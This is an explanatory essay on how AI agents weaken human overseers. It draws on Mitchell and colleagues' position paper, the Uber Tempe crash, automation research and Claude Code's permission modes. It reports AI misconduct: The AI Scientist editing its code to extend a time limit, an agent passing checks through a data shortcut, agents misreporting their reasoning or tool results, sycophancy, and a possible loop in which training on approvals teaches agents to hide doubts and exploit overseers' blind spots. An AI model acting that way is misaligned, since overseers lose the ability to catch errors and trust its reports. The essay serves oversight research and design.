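# How AI agents weaken the people who oversee them, and what developers and deployers can do about it

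## What overseeing an AI agent asks of a person

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model and tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company database to carry out a task of several steps without a person directing each one. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer, an agent asked to move last month's invoices into a new accounting system opens the files, writes a script, runs it, reads the error messages, rewrites the script and reports back. Some actions like these can delete data, spend money or expose private records, so developers and regulators have converged on human oversight as a safeguard, in which a person monitors the agent and can approve, correct or stop it.

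The overseer is the person who oversees an AI agent, and is often also its user. An arrangement has a human in the loop if the overseer must approve, check or correct the agent's work while it operates. Oversight is effective only if the overseer can notice a consequential error and act on it in time. Two organisations affect how well the overseer can do this. The developer (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) builds the agent and its interface, and the deployer puts the agent to work and sets the duties of its staff. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

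### From a goal to an action

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe how an agent works. The user states a goal, and the language model interprets it and breaks it into a plan. An "action layer", made up of tools, memory and connected services, carries out the plan, which changes as errors turn up. At the end the user has a result and a trace, the record of the agent's plans, actions and explanations. People have always delegated actions to machines, but with an agent they also delegate discretion, the choice of how to do the job.

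Things can go wrong both in turning a goal into a plan and in carrying out the plan. In 2024 Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it, though the researchers wanted faster experiments.

A person can step in before, during and after an agent's work. Before the work starts, the overseer can steer the agent by restricting it to certain folders, capping its budget, reviewing its plan or requiring permission prompts, which are requests to approve a single action before the agent carries it out. During the work, the overseer can monitor the trace, answer the prompts and halt the run. Afterwards, the overseer can audit the result and the steps that led to it. Steering requires the overseer to foresee trouble, and monitoring requires reading as fast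 as the agent works. Auditing is the least rushed, but the damage may already be done, and a result can look correct even if the procedure was bad.

In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, for example, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group mean, so the figures fell within tolerance and the run passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

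### The safety driver in Tempe

A full record exists of how one person failed to oversee a self-driving car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

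The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its label for her, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to then suppress hard braking for one second, partly because many such detections were false and partly to let the driver take control. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

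The driver looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she kept it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision.

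Uber's decisions about staffing and supervision matter here as well as the driver's use of a phone. Until the autumn of 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made logging simpler, and the company told investigators that using one person per car let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, among them General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 such reviews identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings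 before the crash.

Uber also kept the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause. Its contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their inattention.

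### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe what an overseer like the driver needs. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, ask when a person can reliably do that, and conclude that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" and does not count.
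- Epistemic access: the person has sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the state of the system, the risk, and what each possible intervention would do.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through with it, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk and will make the effort.

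How much of each condition is enough depends on the setting, and oversight can be more or less effective. On this account, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and one who lacks any of them is the wrong person to blame. People's perceptions of their own role seem to fit this account. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, and it does not show whether a real choice would have made them better at preventing crashes.

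The Tempe driver had causal power: the brakes and steering worked and the road was long enough. Her epistemic access was mixed. She had an unobstructed view of Herzberg from the moment the sensors detected her, but the tablet displayed only the route and the car's movement, and the alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact. Self-control and intention are harder to separate. Sterz and colleagues' example of lost self-control is supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. But the Tempe driver had also put on a television show, against company rules. Psychologists call it "learned carelessness" when someone relaxes after a long spell without bad consequences, and Sterz and colleagues allow that it can count as a failure of self-control or as a drift in intentions. The difference matters in practice because discipline, for which Uber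 had a rule, may correct a bad intention, but the company had to change the job if no normal person could stay attentive in that seat.

Passi and Singh, writing about AI agents, divide oversight differently, into four parts. Knowledge is the user's understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing and interpreting the intermediate steps as well as the output. Control means directing the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools and data or forbidding certain actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or undoing its work, before errors compound. Neither work compares the two lists, but they correspond fairly clearly.

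| Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Control, and the means of intervention |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge and observation |
| Self-control | No component of its own, though timely intervention depends on it |
| Fitting intentions | No component of its own |

Splitting epistemic access into knowledge and observation is useful for agents because an overseer can have one without the other. A biologist can know beforehand that speeds must be averaged fly by fly, yet be unable to see that the agent skipped that step on this run. Intervention depends on the other three components. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, developers emphasised intervention and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account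 of what the agent has done.

The two empty rows concern the overseer's state of mind, much of which depends on the deployer. Passi and Singh ask deployers to assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control to job design, because a stimulating task and some autonomy make it easier to stay attentive.

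### Older research on watching machines

The basic difficulty of overseeing automation predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators in process plants with some examples from flight decks, points out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

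Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions is a deeper problem, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check in real time whether each one is right and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

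Taking over is no easier. Physical skills and working knowledge fade without use, and an operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. In plants under manual control, she noted, operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this, and must step in when something unusual is wrong and the work demands more skill than average. The first generation of supervisors could rely on what they had learned as manual operators, but their successors would not have that experience. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

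The half-hour figure does not apply directly to agents, because an agent's trace is busy and only the line that matters is rare. Watching a test car on a city street falls somewhere between reading a trace and the tasks that produced the figure. Even so, half an hour is far shorter than the intervals in Uber's rules, which required a break only after 4.5 hours of sustained driving and recommended one every 2.5 hours. The Tempe driver had been on public roads for 39 minutes before the crash.

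The psychologist Mica Endsley called the "current picture" situation awareness and divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Someone supervising the invoice agent might see a command that deletes a folder (the first level), realise that the folder holds the only copy of the originals (the second), and foresee that a mistake in the next step could not be repaired (the third). The Tempe driver failed at the first level. Overseers of software agents will often fail at the second, because they see the command on the screen but don't understand what it means.

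Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what automation does to this awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend decisions, and then made it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to reach decisions after the failure. Researchers call such operators "out of the loop". How much control people had kept while using the system was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people understand less of the information they take in when they don't have to do anything with it. The harm they measured was delay. One second of delay can be fatal in a car, but an agent can wait for an answer if it has really paused. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 study, explored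 intermediate levels of automation, which leave the operator part of the task, as a way of keeping people involved.

### Bias, complacency, fatigue and lost skill

Four terms recur in this literature, and writers sometimes run them together. A bookkeeper who oversees the invoice agent can illustrate all of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. For example, an agent proposes to mark a bill as paid, and the bookkeeper agrees although the bank statement shows no payment. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it has usually worked. After a month of correct entries, the bookkeeper stops opening the bank statement. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to each request as a person answers many of them. Fatigue grows with the number of requests, whereas complacency grows with the system's good record, and a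 developer who cuts requests to reduce fatigue may well increase complacency. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after automation has taken it over. A deskilled bookkeeper may read every line carefully, even when rested, and still miss the error.

Tempe was a case of complacency, as the NTSB said. The car had not given the driver suggestions to accept or a stream of requests to answer, and the investigators ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times with the system in control. Research that the NTSB reviewed indicates that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so people monitor a system less effectively as it becomes more reliable. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably.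 It would therefore be wrong to blame laziness, though the rare failures can still kill someone.

### Counting what an overseer catches

Judging whether oversight works means measuring how well it catches errors, which takes three numbers. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that the overseer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the overseer stops.

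Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, 10 of which would do harm, a base rate of 1 percent. A careful overseer refuses 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 20 of the 990 harmless ones. The hit rate is 80 percent, the false alarm rate about 2 percent, and the approval rate 97.2 percent, since 972 requests go through. A second overseer reads nothing and refuses 28 requests at random. This person has the same approval rate but most likely catches none of the harmful actions, so the approval rate alone cannot distinguish the two overseers.

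The reason is in the arithmetic. If *b* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

share of requests refused = *b* × *H* + (1 − *b*) × *F*.

With *b* at 0.01, moving *H* from zero to one changes the total by only one percentage point, and false alarms account for nearly all the rest. A very high approval rate can therefore occur with excellent oversight or with none. Of the careful overseer's 28 refusals, 20 were mistakes. When harm is rare, even a good overseer will be wrong most times they object, which is discouraging and may teach them to stop objecting.

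The approval rate is popular because a developer can read it from the logs. The hit rate is harder to get, since someone has to know which actions were harmful, including those that everyone missed. A deployer can get around this by planting canaries, which are known errors inserted to measure whether the overseer catches them. Uber had no such test. The Tempe driver had never received a reprimand, and in the last quarter of 2017 she earned a performance reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. On almost any trip, a driver who never watched the road would have had the same clean record as an attentive one.

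### Where "scaffolding" comes from

Mitchell and colleagues propose cognitive scaffolding as a remedy. This means interface features from developers and workplace protocols from deployers that support the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. One element is strategic friction, a step added to make the overseer think before accepting or approving the agent's work.

The term "scaffolding" comes from the study of how children learn. In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described a tutor helping children aged three to five build a pyramid out of interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let the children do as much as they could and took charge of the parts that were too hard for them, so that they could concentrate on what they could manage. Wood, Bruner and Ross called this help scaffolding, and it allowed children to finish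 a task they could not have finished alone.

The scaffolding metaphor fits overseers imperfectly, because scaffolding is temporary. A tutor can withdraw help as a child improves, but an overseer gets little practice at a task the agent keeps doing, so the support may have to be permanent. Uber added support of this kind after the crash. It put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that alerts both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the second person and the camera began to address the failures of supervision. It is hard to say how much they helped, because Uber also improved the software, switched the Volvo's emergency braking back on, and resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour.

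## The argument that overseeing agents weakens the overseer, and the remedies proposed

Uber changed the safety driver's job only after the crash in Tempe. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them, so organisations that build and use agents should support the overseer from the start. Their position paper draws on other people's studies of automation, chatbots and coding agents, and reports no new experiment.

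Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi works at Data & Society, a research institute. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. The 2026 paper is about agents with less autonomy, whose work a person still approves and corrects.

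### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight takes attention, judgement and skill at the underlying task.
2. People who use AI systems for long periods lose some of each.
3. The way developers build agents, and deployers use them, adds to the loss.
4. Supporting the overseer should therefore rank as high as making the agent more capable.

Oversight takes attention, judgement and skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing an agent beforehand and checking its output afterwards cannot replace a person overseeing the work as it happens. Testers cannot list in advance everything an agent might do, and testing long sequences of actions takes far more resources than testing single answers. Checking the output misses errors like the fruit-fly shortcut.

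The person in the loop also has several jobs. In aviation, the job is to prevent accidents; in debates about autonomous weapons, it is to authorise consequential acts; and in machine learning, it is to supply feedback that improves the model. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's request may be doing all three while trying to get their own work done.

The claim that agents weaken these abilities is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from other systems. Some of it is the older research on automation that Bainbridge and Endsley began. Some comes from research on chatbots, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call that evidence initial, and brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to catch an agent's mistake. The closest evidence concerns experienced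 developers who oversee coding agents. Some of them treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. But people may take these shortcuts because they are busy, without having lost any ability. Studies of doctors, pilots and programmers address lost skill more directly.

The paper sums up its claim as "oversight degrades the overseer", which covers two different processes. Attention fades over an afternoon and recovers with rest, while skill fades over months and comes back only with practice. The loss of skill seems to come from delegation rather than oversight, because a bookkeeper who handed the invoices to an agent and never checked them would lose the skill at least as fast as one who did check.

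Critics of current designs argue that agents produce reasoning, tool calls and revised plans faster than anyone can read them. Passi and Singh describe a case in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to check the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. Critics also say that interfaces tend to show the agent's recommendation before the person has formed a view, which encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, so a feature that makes the user stop and think looks to them like a defect.

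These arguments make a good case that current designs fail to help the overseer, but a weaker case that they do harm, because Mitchell and colleagues do not compare people who spent months with a typical agent with people who spent months with a better designed one. Their conclusion also depends on the proposed support working, which they invite other researchers to test. An organisation could accept all three premises and decide instead to use agents less, or only for work it can undo.

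### How approvals could train an agent to be easy to approve

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through which weak oversight could shape the agent itself. It has four steps:

1. After long use, the overseer is tired or out of touch with the task, and approves plans because they read well.
2. The developer's logs record these approvals as successes, with nothing to distinguish them from approvals that followed careful reading.
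3. The developer trains the next version on such signals. Training makes whatever earned approval more common, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions, and plans so simplified that they are easy to skim.
4. These outputs give the overseer less reason to stop and think, and the next round begins with a weaker overseer.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever what the developer measures (approval) differs from what the developer wants (a correct action that somebody has checked). Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and here the weak point is the person giving the score. Mitchell and colleagues add that a model might learn which failures overseers tend to miss.

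A made-up example helps to show when the loop would start. Suppose an agent can present the same plan in two ways: a frank version that flags the most doubtful step, and a smooth version that leaves the doubt out. Alert overseers approve the frank version 90 percent of the time and the smooth one 70 percent, because they send some of the smooth plans back for missing detail. Tired overseers approve the frank version 80 percent of the time, since a flagged doubt makes a few of them hesitate, and the smooth one 98 percent. If *t* is the share of reviews that tired overseers carry out, the approval rates are

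frank version = 0.90 − 0.10*t*

smooth version = 0.70 + 0.28*t*

Training on approvals favours the smooth version once *t* exceeds about 0.53. Below that point, it favours frankness and the loop doesn't start. The threshold depends entirely on the invented numbers, and Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate the real ones. But the example suggests that a little fatigue need not start the loop, and that a deployer who keeps overseers alert also improves the developer's training data.

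### Evidence for each step

The evidence that overseers approve carelessly is mixed, as described above. To support the claim that approvals count as success, Mitchell and colleagues cite industry guides to evaluating agents, which use signals such as task completion and user disapproval. But evaluating an agent by a signal is different from training it on that signal. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, although Mitchell and colleagues name no developer that trains on users' approvals of an agent's actions.

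Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers are starting to replace human ratings with ratings by AI models. They take this as a reason not to rely on human feedback to correct a model. The change also counts against the feedback loop they describe, because approvals from tired overseers cannot make training worse if they are not used in it.

There is much better evidence that people like answers that weaken their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts that asked for advice or described something the user had done or might do. The models endorsed the user's action 49 percent more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts were Reddit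 posts about disputes in which the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person the forum had judged in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or did not. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which the researchers made sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

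| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" after sycophantic replies | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the warmth of the reply | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

Neither the warmth of the reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference to these results. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the same researchers reported that participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher. The difference is modest, but if it is consistent, training on such ratings can still make a model more sycophantic.

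Because the researchers assigned people to the two kinds of reply at random, the replies did cause the change in judgement. The change was in how people saw their own quarrels after a single exchange, not in how well they checked a machine's work. Cheng and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which training and engagement metrics reinforce sycophancy, but the researchers did not retrain a model to test this.

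In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude's consumer site. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

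The researchers defined people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. One can rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. They think the true rates of harm are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

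These problems are concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Software development, the subject closest to the work of coding agents, made up about 40 percent of all use and had one of the lowest rates, at less than 1 percent. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill is not in itself disempowering, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Their study therefore gives little direct support to the claim that overseers lose skill.

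It gives more support to the step from approval to training. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer and then use to score a chatbot's answers during training. Although this model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher and did not reliably discourage such replies.

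Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. A feedback loop could have caused this rise, but so could a change in who leaves ratings, and Sharma and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

Mitchell and colleagues call their loop "potential" and cite no deployed agent in which anyone has observed all of it. The studies of sycophancy and disempowerment are both about chatbots. A direct test would need several versions of one agent, each trained on approvals of the previous version, and overseers who check each version's work for errors, some of them planted. If the loop is real, approval should rise from version to version while overseers catch a smaller share of the planted errors.

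### The inventory of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six categories. Most of the mechanisms come from earlier research, and the two marked "new" are their own proposals.

| Category | Mechanisms | Who implements it | Main failure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own decision before seeing the agent's; choosing whether and when to see the agent's answer; questions at high-stakes moments; explicit verification before a consequential step | Developer | Anchoring and automation bias |
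| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; review of related actions in one batch; automated checks where no judgement is necessary; interfaces that direct attention; a second reviewer | Developer, with second reviews by the deployer | Approval fatigue and habitual agreement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking of review times and of how often the overseer disagrees; tracking of whether the overseer seeks more information as stakes rise (new); tracking of whether the agent's style changes as the overseer tires (new); planted errors; audits; "guardian agents" that look for weakening oversight | Developer builds it, deployer acts on the results | Decline that nobody has noticed |
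| Training and exercises | Regular work without the agent; practice in judging fluent but wrong output; practice in noticing one's own lapses | Deployer | Deskilling and misplaced trust |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks; shifts for long-running work | Deployer | Fatigue |
| Role design | Overseers with the right expertise; separation of the overseer from anyone who gains by approval; no targets that punish scrutiny | Deployer | Lack of expertise and reasons to approve by default |

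The last column is a simplification. In an appendix, Mitchell and colleagues compare the six categories with six goals, such as preventing fatigue and supporting judgement, and say the categories help in 34 of the 36 combinations. This makes the inventory a good checklist but a poor guide for a deployer who can adopt only two or three measures. It also doesn't rank the mechanisms or estimate how much each one helps.

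In discussing how to combine measures, Mitchell and colleagues distinguish strategic friction from breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits, which don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment of approval and so can still work when that judgement is poor. Strategic friction, such as a box that asks for a reason, does depend on it, because a tired person can type anything into the box. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

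They also acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, an overseer who knows that the software times each review can leave the page open without reading it.

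### A retailer's refund agent

Suppose an online retailer receives 400 refund requests a day. An agent reads each request, looks up the order and recommends a refund or a refusal, and three clerks approve or reject every recommendation.

The retailer would do well to start with decision design, because the number of approvals wears the clerks out. It could let the agent pay refunds below £30 by itself if the warehouse has scanned the returned item, which might cover 300 of the 400 refunds. An automatic check could block any refund that exceeds the price paid or repeats an earlier one. The clerks could then review the 80 medium-sized refunds in batches, grouped by the reason for the return, and the 20 largest one at a time.

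Strategic friction would suit those 20 cases. A clerk would read the complaint and the order, record a decision, and only then see the agent's recommendation. At three minutes a case, this would take the team an hour a day. Doing it for all 400 would take 20 hours, most of three clerks' combined working day.

For behavioural monitoring, the retailer could track how long reviews take and occasionally plant a false request, such as one for a parcel that never left the warehouse. A clerk who misses it gets a break or more training. To use the two new proposals, the retailer would check whether clerks open the order history more often for a £500 refund than for a £50 one, and whether the agent's summaries become shorter and more confident late in a shift. A change in the summaries may have an ordinary explanation, such as simpler cases arriving in the evening.

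Management is responsible for the other three categories. Clerks could handle refunds without the agent one morning a week, and switch to answering the phone after two hours of reviewing. The retailer could drop any target for cases closed per hour. It could also prevent a manager whose bonus depends on customer ratings from approving refunds, since generous refunds please customers.

Some of these measures take little effort, but a morning without the agent takes up about a tenth of each clerk's week, whether or not a serious error ever turns up. The plan also leaves the 300 small refunds unchecked, and a customer who discovers the limit can claim £29 again and again, so the retailer would have to audit a sample. In the short run, the retailer can learn little about any one clerk from planted requests. If a clerk catches eight out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the clerk's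 true hit rate runs from about 45 to 97 percent.

### Recommendations to builders and deployers

Passi and Singh make three recommendations to agent builders and three to deployers. They want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it, to provide controls for steering an agent and guidance on using them, and to be selective about what they show.

The fruit-fly laboratory is a good example of selective checking. An agent there had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, since he could learn more from a glance at it than from a long log. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

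Even a good cue won't reveal every error. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame without making the plot look wrong.

Steering the agent has drawbacks too. The laboratory's team compared short prompts, which gave the agent a goal and the data, with long ones that also explained intermediate steps and file conventions. In one small trial the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long prompt cost more to run. Long prompts also leave the scientist doing much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

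Passi and Singh think deployers should insist on access to the relevant logs and on independent assessment as conditions of adopting an agent. They say deployers should also decide who may halt the agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and give those people the time and training to do it. Teams and the organisation as a whole should review the agents' work, as well as individual users.

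The two sets of proposals agree that developers and deployers must share a burden that now falls on users, but Passi is an author of both works, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with the overseer's state of mind, and Passi and Singh with the overseer's information and power. Passi and Singh's six recommendations do not mention breaks, rotation or planted errors. The inventory includes audits, but it doesn't give deployers a right to the developer's logs or specify who may stop the agent. At the retailer, an alert and well-trained clerk who spotted a fraud could not stop it without the authority to freeze the payments.

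The proposals also address each other's weaknesses. Clicking on a result to see the agent's reasoning helps only if that reasoning is accurate, and Passi and Singh themselves warn that agents' accounts of their own reasoning are often incomplete or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. A builder who adds the click feature should therefore link each result to that record.

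### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that authorising an agent's actions while following a plan with many steps is different from evaluating search results. That is true, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. They also point to the brain study and to users' complaints on blogs and Reddit, which are weak evidence of how people will do after years of practice. They also argue that agents change too fast for people to adapt, and that training models to reason better can make them invent tools or misreport what a tool returned. This argument is more persuasive, because it is hard to learn a system's typical errors if they keep changing.

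They could have made a stronger reply by citing the research on complacency, which finds that people do adapt to a system that usually works, but by watching it less.

Another objection is that better tools, such as explanations and logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are tools. But they reply that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and help only someone with the attention and skill to evaluate them. They add that an interface cannot by itself fix long sessions or an overseer's poor understanding of the task. This is the best of their replies, and Uber's decisions about staffing and supervision support it. They may still underestimate tools a little, since software can enforce breaks and a developer can reduce approval fatigue by having the agent ask less often.

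The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations and safety frameworks require oversight now. Regulations do require it, but that does not show that oversight does any good. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that no agent can perfectly serve users who want conflicting things, and that training on people's preferences won't help if people prefer answers that make them less careful. The evidence on sycophancy supports this last point, at least for chatbots.

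A more moderate version of this objection is harder to answer: a better agent can make the work safer even if the overseer becomes much worse at catching harm. For a base rate *b* of harmful actions and a hit rate *H*, the share of actions that are harmful and uncaught is *b* × (1 − *H*). With *b* at 1 percent and *H* at 80 percent, 20 harmful actions in 10,000 get through. Suppose a better agent cuts *b* to 0.1 percent, and the overseer becomes so complacent that *H* falls to 40 percent. Then 6 in 10,000 get through.

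Mitchell and colleagues do not address this case directly, but there are two replies to it. A deployer who trusts the better agent will probably give it more to do, and with ten times as many actions, missed harms rise from 20 to 60. The harms may also differ in kind. If the rare, unfamiliar failures that worried Bainbridge are also the most severe, total harm could rise even as the number of errors falls.

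## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic that reads, writes and runs software on a developer's own machine. Its permission prompts are an unusually well documented case of approval fatigue, because Anthropic has published how often users approve the agent's requests and, from an experiment, how often people catch a dangerous one. The company concluded that most users are poor reviewers, and in August 2026 it began having a second AI model review requests by default.

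### How the agent asks

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, the agent reads the project's files without asking for approval. Before it edits a file, runs a command or accesses the network, it displays the action and waits for the developer to allow or refuse it. This is called Manual mode, and it was the default until August 2026. A developer can get dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day's work.

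A developer can reduce the number of permission prompts with allow rules, which approve a kind of command in advance. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs the project's tests. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" approves almost anything, because a Python script can do whatever the developer's account can do. Another option is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, whoever approved it. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of maintenance because the user has to configure each new capability.

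The permission mode determines what happens to actions that no rule covers. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes six.

| Mode | What runs without a question | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and other harmless look-ups | The user approves or refuses each action |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands inside the project folder | The user approves or refuses each action |
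| Plan | Research for a written plan | The user approves the plan or sends it back before any editing starts |
| Auto | Reading, and edits inside the project folder | A classifier allows or blocks each action |
| Don't ask | Reading, and whatever the user allowed in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few extreme actions, such as deleting the home folder, can still bring up a prompt |

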